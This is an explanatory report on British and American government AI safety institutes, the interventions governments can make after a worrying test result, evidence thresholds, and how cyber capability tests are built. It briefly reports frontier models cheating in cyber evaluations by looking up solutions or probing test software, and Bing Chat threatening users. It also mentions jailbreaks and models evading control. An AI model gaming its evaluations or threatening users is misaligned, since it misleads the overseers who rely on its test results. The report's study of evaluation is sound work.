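# Government AI safety institutes as a source of evidence for intervening in frontier AI development

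## What the institutes are and which decisions they serve

An AI safety institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models and advises its government on the results. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and several other countries have followed. Most of these institutes produce evidence but cannot approve or ban a model. A minister or the company that built the model usually decides what to do with that evidence.

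Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 they include the strongest versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. After training such a model at great expense, a company either offers it over the internet while keeping it on its own computers, or publishes its weights (the numbers that training produces) so that anyone with enough hardware can run a copy. Publishing the weights limits what a government can do later, because a company can switch off a model it hosts but nobody can recall downloaded copies.

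These models are general-purpose, so a model that can repair a firm's software may also be able to write an attack on it. Developers therefore add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or filtering what users send. A technique that gets past these safeguards is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. A tester might have a model try to break into a simulated company network and count how often it succeeds, or hire specialists to attack the model's safeguards for a week. A pre-deployment test is an evaluation done before outside users get the model.

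Developers run such tests themselves and publish many of the results in long reports called system cards. Governments wanted their own testers partly because a developer chooses which tests to run, how hard to push the model and what to publish, all for a product it wants to sell. Some of the relevant knowledge is also secret. The people who best understand what would help someone build a chemical weapon work for the state and cannot share what they know with a company. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that the American institute's agreements with developers allow tests in classified settings, with evaluators from several agencies. And each developer mostly knows its own models, while an institute can put rival models through the same tests. The British institute had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, according to its director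 in Beaumont (2025), *Our 2025 year in review*. But a developer has had its model for longer and knows far more about how it was made, so a government's test is not better by default.

### The British and American institutes

The British institute opened as the AI Safety Institute around the time of the AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. It grew out of a task force that the government had formed earlier that year. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and narrowed its brief, giving priority to crime and national security and dropping bias and free speech. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* lists the Home Office, the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre among the institute's partners, and also mentions a new team for criminal misuse.

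The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no regulatory powers. According to its website, it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. It researches cyber attacks, the strength of safeguards, whether models behave as their makers intend, whether they could copy themselves or evade control, and how they influence people's views. In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), HM Treasury promises the institute an additional £120 million but doesn't specify over what period.

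The US AI Safety Institute began in November 2023, under President Biden's executive order on AI, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. In 2024 it got a director and signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes his complaint that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations".

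The centre's latest name follows a September 2026 order in which President Trump told federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*). NIST's official page for the centre is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI, the centre's name for most of 2026, is still easier to use.

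According to NIST, the centre is to be industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for hidden backdoors and is responsible for resisting burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. NIST's list of these duties does not mention testing whether a model might deceive its overseers, which is an established research topic at UK AISI. The list does not forbid such tests, but an American official who received a worrying result from one could tie it less easily to the centre's mandate.

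CAISI is much smaller than the British institute. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brings the year's total to about $15 million. The loan probably explains why published comparisons of the two budgets differ. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), puts the $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, while Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. If the staff ratio is right, CAISI employs dozens of people.

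The Trump administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would raise CAISI's budget to $27 million and pay for 34 new AI posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), the charter for a July hearing. Congress would have to approve the money. A separate bill to write the centre into law would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, told the same hearing that the centre needed closer to $100 million.

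CAISI is still formally part of NIST, whose head is also CAISI's acting director. In October 2026, however, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House.

### Testers and regulators

The US road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets standards that manufacturers must meet. The British and American AI institutes test frontier models but can't set binding standards for them. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI, the American institute. Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements for access to the models.

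Separating testing from enforcement has some advantages. A company may show more to a tester who cannot fine it, and testers can report an ambiguous result without starting a legal process. The drawback is that a clear result may lead to no action.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act of 2024. The Office can test a model itself, and the Commission can fine the developer or have the model taken off the European market. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, France, India and Australia also have institutes or similar bodies, which are much closer to Britain's institute than to the AI Office. Most of them compare methods through an international network.

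### What a government can do

A government worried by a test result has roughly six ways to intervene, from making a request to stopping a model before it is built. Different authorities hold the power to use them.

The mildest intervention is to ask the developer to fix a safeguard. It is the only one an institute can carry out alone, because anyone may ask. Beaumont reports that UK AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. The developer decides whether and how quickly to fix them.

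A government can also warn banks, hospitals and network operators about what attackers will soon be able to do, and pay for better protection. This requires money and early warning, but no authority over the developer. In Britain, the package that HM Treasury announced includes £60 million for AI-based cyber defences and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) notes another £40 million for a unit that will respond to incidents involving rogue agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks through software tools and have escaped their users' control. An institute supplies the early warning, and ministers and security agencies act on it.

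The next option is staged or restricted release, in which the developer opens a model to a small group first and to the public later, or never. Companies sometimes choose this themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies, so that they could strengthen their defences. Governments can also ask for it. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that OpenAI put off the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and limited it to vetted partners. The US Commerce Department can order a restricted release under export law, and the European Commission can do so under the AI Act. Britain has no statute written for the purpose, so a minister there would have to rely on persuasion.

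Reporting and audit duties oblige developers to tell the state about their tests and accidents, or to let outsiders check them. Only a legislature can create these duties. The EU has done so, and California passed a law in 2025 that makes large developers report serious safety incidents. At the federal level, the heads of leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments in September 2026 that include external audits, but ABC News found that the administration had not said how it would monitor them. One draft bill in the House would go further and require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor, though not to take the auditor's advice.

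The fifth option, withdrawing a model that people already use, was largely theoretical until 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, would need an export licence to use its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) describes the licence requirement. It was not a recall, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it could not sort its users by nationality quickly enough. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called them the first major use of American export law against AI models themselves, after earlier controls on chips and hardware. In Europe, the Commission can order a withdrawal under the AI Act, but neither CAISI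 nor UK AISI can order one anywhere.

A government also cannot withdraw a model once copies of its weights have spread. When the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June 2026, CAISI could assess the model, but no American order could have retrieved the copies. For open-weight models, governments have to act before publication or rely on their defenders afterwards.

The strongest intervention is a halt to training. No institute can order one, and no law in the United States, Britain or the EU is designed to let a minister do so. An American president could try to stretch an existing statute, much as the June order stretched export law, but it is unclear how the courts would respond. Institutes also mostly test models whose training is finished or nearly so, so a frightening result usually comes too late to stop that model's training and would have to be used in arguing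 about the next model.

### From the testing team to the public

An invented example may help show how a test result gets passed on. Suppose that UK AISI receives a new model three weeks before launch, with its safeguards removed. (Edwards says developers frequently give such versions to CAISI, its American counterpart, too.) The testers have the model attack a simulated company network. It takes over the whole network in three out of ten attempts, while earlier models never got past the halfway point.

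The team first checks whether the result is right. They read the logs to see whether the model really broke in or found a flaw in the test, and they repeat the runs with a larger computing budget in case three in ten is too low. This takes several days of the three weeks. Then they send the result to the developer, whose engineers try to reproduce it. If the version meant for the public refuses the same task, the danger depends on how well the refusal holds, so a second team attacks the safeguards and, say, finds a jailbreak in two days. The developer patches it. The company sets the launch date, and there may or may not be time to test the patch before then.

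Meanwhile, a short note goes through the department to the minister, with a copy to the National Cyber Security Centre. In it, the three-in-ten result is replaced by a description such as "can take over a small and poorly defended network without human help". The minister will want to know whether attackers can already do this with other tools, whether the patch will last, and what she is supposed to do. She can warn defenders that afternoon, but she has to ask the company if she wants the launch delayed.

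In Washington the note would go to the Commerce Secretary, whose department does have legal power to intervene, under export law, but he might not act on it. Before the June order, CAISI's head was reportedly briefed on the technical capabilities of the model in dispute, and CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer concluded that the evaluations had little influence on what happened.

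The public is the last to hear of an institute's findings and learns the least about them. The institute may publish a summary weeks later, without the details that would help an attacker. More often, readers find a few lines in the developer's system card. Transformer noted that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none from CAISI. By then, the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

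## How test results are meant to settle when and how to act

### The evidence dilemma

Officials deciding about a new AI model usually know less than they would like, and by the time they know more, the model may already be in wide use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may impose a useless or harmful measure, which can be hard to remove. A government that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm it could have prevented. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which covers research published before December 2025 and recommends no policies. UK AISI supplied part of its secretariat.

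Some governments decide which models to regulate by how much computing power was used to train them. That made sense when bigger training runs were the main way to get a better model. Developers have since learned to improve models by giving them more computing power when they answer questions, which these rules don't count. Bengio and colleagues think this may weaken the rules. If so, the rules will have become outdated within a few years of their adoption.

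Waiting also has a drawback, because the facts can change within a few months. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists what companies disclosed about their own models in the first half of 2025. In February, OpenAI rated the risk from its newest model as medium for weapons, cyber attacks and autonomy. In April, it wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Major legislation typically takes years, but a legislature that began hearings in February would have been relying on outdated information by the summer.

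More testing would only partly speed up the gathering of evidence. Researchers cannot yet reliably predict what a model will do in the world from what it did in a test. Developers keep much of what they know about their models private. A company that delays a launch for more tests may lose customers to one that does not. A state institute can help with the first two problems by doing research on testing and getting access to models that outsiders never see, but it can do little about competition.

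The dilemma is also harder to resolve for some risks than for others. Officials have plenty of real-world data on scams that use AI-generated voices and images, and a growing amount on cyber attacks. For biological weapons, or for an AI system that escapes its operators' control, they have to rely on laboratory studies, modelling and theory, because waiting for real-world data could mean waiting for the harm to happen.

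### Whether rules should wait for evidence of harm

In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to reduce future risks from advanced AI. He wrote that the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him in an open letter that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes both statements, along with similar ones from researchers and investors, and argues against them.

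There is a good case for wanting evidence first. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, object that nobody has past data to calibrate the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI. If one official puts it at 1 per cent and another at 30, and neither can show the other to be wrong, a cost-benefit calculation will just reflect its author's assumptions. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, says that laws already govern computer systems, and he would depart from them only once people understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds to that from existing tools. Otherwise a government could spend its effort on a danger that search engines had already created.

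Mistaken rules also hurt people, though those people are harder to identify. A hospital may get a useful system two years late, or a small company may drop a product because it cannot afford the lawyers. Bad rules are also hard to undo. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues use the history of the internet to show that early choices can lock in later ones. They conclude that developers should build safety in early, but the same history is a reason to be careful with early regulation.

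*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), an article by seventeen researchers, presents the most moderate version of this position. Casper and colleagues quote it as demanding a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy. That allows less committal measures on weaker evidence, and it is much easier to defend than a general demand for proof.

Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Developers choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms also get less attention because they are harder to measure. For example, researchers can count openly hostile statements about a group of people much more easily than subtle associations. A good safety record can also be misleading when the feared accident is rare and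 large. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth, and those successes helped engineers discount the warnings.

They also compare today's debate with earlier ones over tobacco and fossil fuels, in which companies called for more research in order to delay regulation. They add that five of *A Path*'s seventeen authors had commercial affiliations that the article did not list. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties and the history of tobacco don't show whether the evidence about AI is strong enough to act on. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues also discuss tobacco and oil, but say they do not ascribe the same motives to AI companies. The comparison does support the view that a company holding most of the evidence should not be the one to decide when there is enough of it.

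Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Poor understanding of a risk can justify postponing a ban, but it hardly justifies postponing a disclosure requirement, because disclosure would improve that understanding.

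They list fifteen process measures that would produce evidence, starting with government institutes and including registers of advanced models, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the EU had nine fully in place. Britain and the United States each had only the institute, so they had a body to study the evidence but did not require anyone to supply it.

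Developers might object that fifteen sets of paperwork are a burden, and that the information will be used to justify heavier rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do the most demanding items on the list, and that if disclosure does lead to heavier rules, it will be because people found the information persuasive. I find the second reply stronger.

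The first leaves out smaller firms and does not account for the state's cost of reading the information it collects. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues cite an estimate that the American cybersecurity agency would spend billions of dollars over ten years handling mandatory cyber incident reports, though they expect the benefits to be far larger.

The two camps have since moved closer together. Newsom commissioned the California report in the month of his veto, and Rishi Bommasani, one of its two lead writers, was also first author on *A Path*. The report recommends disclosure duties, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, all of which are on Casper and colleagues' list. It also accepts predictions, simulations and adversarial tests as evidence, arguing that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great harm. Later in 2025 California passed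 a process regulation law covering safety frameworks and incident reporting. The harder question is how much evidence should be enough to restrict a model.

### If-then commitments and thresholds

One way to settle when and how to act is to agree on the response before the test results arrive. In an if-then commitment, a developer or a government says what it will do if a test produces a specified finding. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices to create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer will tighten its security, control who can use the model and monitor use in real time. The level of ability that triggers the response is called a threshold.

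So far, companies have set most of the thresholds themselves. Sixteen developers promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks in force at the end of 2025 differed a good deal. OpenAI had a "High" level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" level for models that could open new ones. At the "Critical" level, it would halt further development until its safeguards were good enough. Meta would not release a model at its own "High" level. xAI tied its thresholds to scores on public benchmarks. The same test result could therefore stop a release at one company and lead only to added safeguards at another.

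Governments have done less to set thresholds. The American executive order of June 2026 provides for a cyber threshold based on classified tests, but there is no common international standard. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) points out that nobody has published an authoritative and generally accepted set of thresholds, although governments made this a goal at the Seoul summit.

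Most existing thresholds are capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do. One example would be that the model takes over a simulated network in at least three of ten attempts, which a testing team can check in a laboratory. A risk threshold concerns the harm that would probably follow, such as a given yearly chance of an attack that cuts off a city's electricity. Checking it also requires estimating how many people would attempt the attack, how well the safeguards would hold and how good the city's defences are. Aviation and nuclear power have explicit numerical limits on risk, which AI developers typically lack.

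A capability threshold is a stand-in for a risk threshold, and it can overstate or understate the risk. A model may cross the threshold because it can explain how to make a toxin, even if the people using it could never obtain the ingredients. Another model may stay below the threshold in every test and still do damage because millions of people use it or someone combines it with other tools. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends combining capability tests with threat analysis and assessments of likely impact. This gives officials a better measure of risk, but it relies on more estimates that they can dispute.

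The computing power used to train a model is a cruder measure and only weakly indicates danger, but anyone with access to the developer's records can check it before any tests are run. A law might apply, for instance, to any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Casper and colleagues defend such thresholds for process regulation, where a mistake means that a company does unnecessary paperwork. They would want a government to weigh the costs and benefits carefully before using one to keep a model off the market.

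Fixing the threshold beforehand matters because everyone finds it harder to be impartial once the result is known. A company with a launch date next week has a strong reason to play down a worrying score, and a minister who has just read an alarming headline may overreact to a minor one. Setting the threshold early also lets testers know what to measure and gives engineers time to prepare the safeguards. People who disagree about whether models will ever become dangerous can still agree on what to do if that happens, since the sceptics expect never to have to act on the agreement.

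A commitment also has to specify what happens when a test is inconclusive. Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 when it could not show that the model was below the threshold, although it had not shown that the model was above it either. Under a rule that required proof of danger, the same test would have led to no action. Google uses an alert for a similar purpose, setting it below the critical level so that there is time to prepare. For cyber attacks, a model reaches the critical level if it makes high-impact attacks at least ten times cheaper. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the cyber alert in 2025. How far below the critical level an alert should be depends on how fast models improve.

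A company that sets its own threshold can also change it, which is a clear weakness of this approach. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no established way to check a developer's decision to accept a risk before release, and that outsiders have seldom assessed whether companies follow their frameworks. Some revision is necessary because tests become too easy and better measures are developed, and Bommasani, Singer and colleagues want governments to be able to replace the measure as well as the threshold value. But a revision is much easier to trust if it is made publicly before a test than if it is made afterward.

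### A worked decision

One can calculate the value of a test by putting numbers on the decision it informs. The numbers below are invented, and the units do not matter. Suppose a new model has a 0.2 probability of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes society a loss of 100, and releasing a safe one causes no loss. Restricting the model causes a loss of 15 whether or not it is dangerous, because people can no longer use it.

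Without a test, releasing the model has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20. Restricting it has a loss of 15, so restriction is the better choice even though the model is probably safe.

Now suppose that an institute has a test that catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones. The government restricts the model if the test flags it and allows its release otherwise. The expected cost is the sum of the four possible outcomes' costs, each multiplied by its probability. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a weaker test that catches only 40 per cent of dangerous models.

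| What happens | Cost | Probability, good test | Expected cost, good test | Probability, weak test | Expected cost, weak test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, flagged and restricted | 15 | 0.16 | 2.4 | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| Dangerous, missed and released | 100 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 0.12 | 12.0 |
| Safe, flagged and restricted | 15 | 0.08 | 1.2 | 0.08 | 1.2 |
| Safe, cleared and released | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
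| Total | | 1.00 | 7.6 | 1.00 | 14.4 |

The good test cuts the expected cost from 15 to 7.6, so it is worth 7.4. The weak test cuts it only to 14.4, so it is worth 0.6. The difference might come entirely from elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do through tools, prompting and computing budget. With too little time or budget, the same team using the same tasks will miss dangerous models it would otherwise have caught.

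A test is useful only if its result can change the decision. Restriction costs 15 and prevents a loss of 100 if the model is dangerous, so it is worthwhile whenever the probability of danger is above 15 per cent. A clean result from the good test lowers that probability from 20 to about 5 per cent (0.04 ÷ 0.76), and the government can release the model with some confidence. A clean result from the weak test lowers it only to about 14 per cent (0.12 ÷ 0.84), just below the threshold. If the test caught fewer than about 36 per cent of dangerous models, the probability would stay above 15 per cent even after a clean result, and the government should restrict the model whatever the test found.

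A bad test can be worse than no test if officials trust it. Suppose a test catches only 20 per cent of dangerous models, but the minister thinks it catches 80 per cent and releases every model it clears. The expected loss is then 17.8, compared with 15 if she had restricted every model without testing. An institute should therefore report how much effort it put into testing as well as what it found.

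A good test can also settle some disagreements about whether to release a model, even when people still disagree about the probability of danger. Suppose a sceptic puts that probability at 5 per cent and his colleague puts it at 20. Without a test, the sceptic would release the model, at an expected loss of 5, and his colleague would restrict it. If the test flags the model, the sceptic's probability rises to about 30 per cent and his colleague's to about 67, so both want to restrict it. If the test clears the model, both want to release it.

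The calculation is much simpler than any real decision. Danger comes in degrees, and nobody knows the probability of a disaster or how much harm it would do. Institutes rarely know what share of dangerous models they catch, because they have no set of known dangerous models to test against. The calculation also counts losses to society as a whole, while a developer may bear only part of them. If the developer in the example bore the whole loss of 15 from a restriction but only a tenth of the damage from a release, it would lose less by releasing the model even if it were certain the model was dangerous (10 against 15). Real companies also care about their reputation and about not hurting people, but the example shows why a threshold that suits a developer may not suit the public.

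### When the result comes too late

The calculation so far assumes that the government has the test result before it has to decide. If the developer has already published the model's weights, the result cannot change the release. The expected cost of that release is 20 however good the test is, and even if nobody runs it. Officials can still use the result to warn defenders or prepare for the next model, but the test no longer has its value of 7.4 for this decision.

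Officials who expect this should compare the choices before release. If no result will arrive in time, withholding the weights, with a loss of 15, is better than publishing them, with an expected loss of 20. If a result is coming, waiting for it is better than either, provided that the loss from delay is below 7.4, or below 0.6 with the weak test. The case for making a company wait therefore depends heavily on how good the test is, and an institute that asks for three more weeks should be able to say what it would learn in that time.

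A late result is more useful when the developer still hosts the model, but how much more depends on the harm done before the result arrives. Suppose that withdrawal also costs 15 and that a quarter of the harm from a dangerous model happens by then. Releasing first and testing afterwards has an expected cost of 11.6, which is worse than testing first but better than restricting the model without a test. If half of the harm happens before the result, the expected cost rises to 15.6, slightly worse than restricting the model without a test.

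This gives a developer a reason to offer a model over the internet for a while before publishing the weights. Bengio and colleagues describe staged release, to progressively larger groups, as a way to find faults before a model is widely available. Evidence from the early stages is useful only if the company is still willing to stop the release.

### Matching the intervention to the finding

A real government has options beyond restricting or releasing a model, from asking for a repair to halting the training of new models. Any of these measures is worth taking if the probability of danger, multiplied by the harm the measure would prevent, is greater than the burden it imposes. Less burdensome measures therefore need less evidence, but even strong evidence of danger does not justify a measure that would prevent little of the harm.

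Only the marginal harm counts, meaning the harm that a restriction would prevent. In the example, restriction cost 15 and prevented a loss of 100, so it needed a probability above 15 per cent. If attackers could already do most of the same damage with another model, restriction might prevent a loss of only 30, and the probability would have to exceed 50 per cent. A high score is therefore not enough to justify a restriction, and a government has to test the alternative models too. Bengio and colleagues report that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones in late 2025, so restricting a closed model may only delay the harm by some months. That can still be worthwhile if banks and hospitals use the months to repair their software.

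Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers centre their reasoning on marginal risk, but Bengio and colleagues describe a weakness in this approach, which is that small increases add up. If ten models in a row each raise the risk of a serious attack by 10% over the model before, none looks very alarming next to its predecessor, but the final risk is about 2.6 times the original. An institute can avoid this by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had in 2023.

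Permanent harm justifies acting on a lower probability than reversible harm does, because there will be no second chance to act on better evidence. Unlike a leaked password, which can be changed, a pathogen that has started to spread cannot be recalled, and neither can a model's weights once they are published. Interventions can also be hard to undo, so a permanent ban needs more support than a temporary pause.

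Finally, the measure has to address the cause the tests found. Suppose testers get a model to give detailed help with a biological weapon. If they used a jailbreak, the fault is in the safeguards, and the developer should repair them. If they tested a version without safeguards, they have shown what the model can do, and the next question is whether the safeguards on the public version hold. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the safeguards offer little protection because users can remove them, so the government should focus on the plan to publish. If the attacker would still have to order DNA from a supplier, screening those orders may prevent more harm than any rule about one model, because it works whichever model the attacker used.

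Asking a developer to repair a safeguard requires the least evidence. One jailbreak that the developer can reproduce is enough, and nobody has to show that a criminal has used it. A team that finds no jailbreak may still have missed one, especially if it had little time or limited access.

A warning to defenders can be justified even without a dangerous model, as long as attackers will probably have a certain capability soon, from whatever source. A trend across several models may show this better than a test of one. But the warning has to be specific enough for its recipients to act on. A hospital can act on the news that AI systems now find a particular kind of flaw in old software, but can do little if told only that AI is getting better at hacking. False alarms also do harm, because people stop listening to warnings.

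To justify a staged or restricted release, a government should be able to show that the model can do something seriously harmful that existing tools cannot, and that the safeguards planned for the public version may not prevent it. It should also explain what the delay is for, whether that is to let vetted companies fix their systems or to let the developer improve the safeguards. Without such a plan, the restriction only postpones the problem.

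To justify reporting and audit duties, the government only has to show that it lacks information it needs and that developers have it, not that any model is dangerous. Casper and colleagues argue for process regulation on this basis. In the United States, such duties must also respect the constitutional protection of free speech, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. According to Bommasani and colleagues, courts are more likely to uphold a duty to disclose if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is not excessive. A duty to report test scores would probably be easier to defend on those grounds than a duty to publish an opinion about existential risk.

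Withdrawing a model needs stronger evidence than restricting it before release, because people have come to depend on it. Bengio and colleagues note that a small number of models underlie products in healthcare, finance and education, so switching one off can disrupt all of them at once. If withdrawal cost 40 in the earlier example instead of 15, and still prevented a loss of 100, it would be justified only if the probability of danger were above 40 per cent. The government would also have to show that a repair or a narrower restriction would not be enough. Evidence that people are already using the model to cause serious harm would greatly strengthen the case for withdrawal, as long as those people could not switch to another model.

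A halt to training is the hardest intervention to justify, since evidence that a model would be dangerous if released is normally a reason not to release it. A halt makes sense if the danger arises inside the company. Thieves might steal the weights, for example, and Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to keep out the most capable attackers. The model might also act against its developers during training or testing. To support a halt, an institute would need evidence about the company's security or the behaviour of its unreleased models, and a pre-deployment test of the finished product may provide neither.

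## Tests of what a model can do

A government needs to know what a model can do before it warns defenders or asks a developer to hold back a release. A capability test gives the model a task that would be dangerous if done for a malicious user and records whether the model succeeds.

### How testers build a capability test

Testers start by picking a harm, such as a criminal taking over a company's network, and listing the steps needed to cause it. Then they ask which of those steps require scarce skills that a model might supply. They can't test for a threat they haven't thought of, so a mistake at this stage affects all the later ones.

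Next, the institutes build the tasks. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes question sets that a computer marks, longer written tasks such as planning a laboratory experiment, and agent tasks, in which the model works through a problem with software tools. For cyber attacks, the simplest agent tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden string of characters. The institute sorts these challenges by the experience a person would need to solve them, from a technically minded beginner to an expert with at least ten years in the field. It keeps the details of its riskiest tasks secret to prevent misuse, so outsiders cannot check them.

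A model's score means little without a human baseline. In chemistry and biology, people with doctorates answer the same questions as the models. For cyber tasks, UK AISI uses the time an expert would need. According to its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed experts on more than a third of its shorter, self-contained cyber tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and the institute has few timings for those. Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and have little trouble with others that people find hard.

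Testers next try to elicit the model's full abilities. In its cyber tests, UK AISI gives models access to the open internet and turns off the developers' filters to match what a capable attacker could do. Testers also work on the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and organises its work. The AISI trends report describes an experiment in which the institute spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model without changing the model itself. The model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by almost 10 percentage points, and it needed only about 13 per cent as many tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) to reach a success rate of 25 per cent.

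The last step is scoring. A cyber task is easy to score because the flag is either right or wrong. For written laboratory plans, other AI models give marks against a list of criteria, and the institute is still working out how far to trust those marks. It also has to choose how to report repeated attempts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* identifies pass rates as the main statistic in UK AISI's pre-deployment tests. One kind, called pass@k, is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A model with a 30 per cent chance of success on each attempt therefore has about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. An official reading a pass rate needs to know how many attempts the model had at each task.

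A model can also pass a test by cheating, and if nobody notices, the result is recorded as a success. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model the institute checked for cheating in its cyber tests attempted it at least some of the time. Some searched the internet for the solution, and others probed the test software for the answer. The institute's staff therefore read the transcripts before publishing any capability result, and to the best of their knowledge no cheating has inflated a published score.

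### The Last Ones

In late 2024, UK AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested two models before release, publishing their evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November and OpenAI's o1 on 18 December. Cyber tests have since had to become much harder. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks two years before that evaluation. In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

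A capture-the-flag challenge tests one skill at a time, while a real attack may involve dozens of steps across many machines. So the institute built The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). The attack has 32 steps, from looking over a company's network to taking complete control of it. The attacker starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the initial break-in. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. It gave each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

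Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Most of that lead came from the three complete attempts, since the other seven averaged about 18 steps.

In May, UK AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10. The later version of Mythos Preview also completed the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed Cooling Tower after getting stuck in the part with ordinary office computers, so its failure was weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

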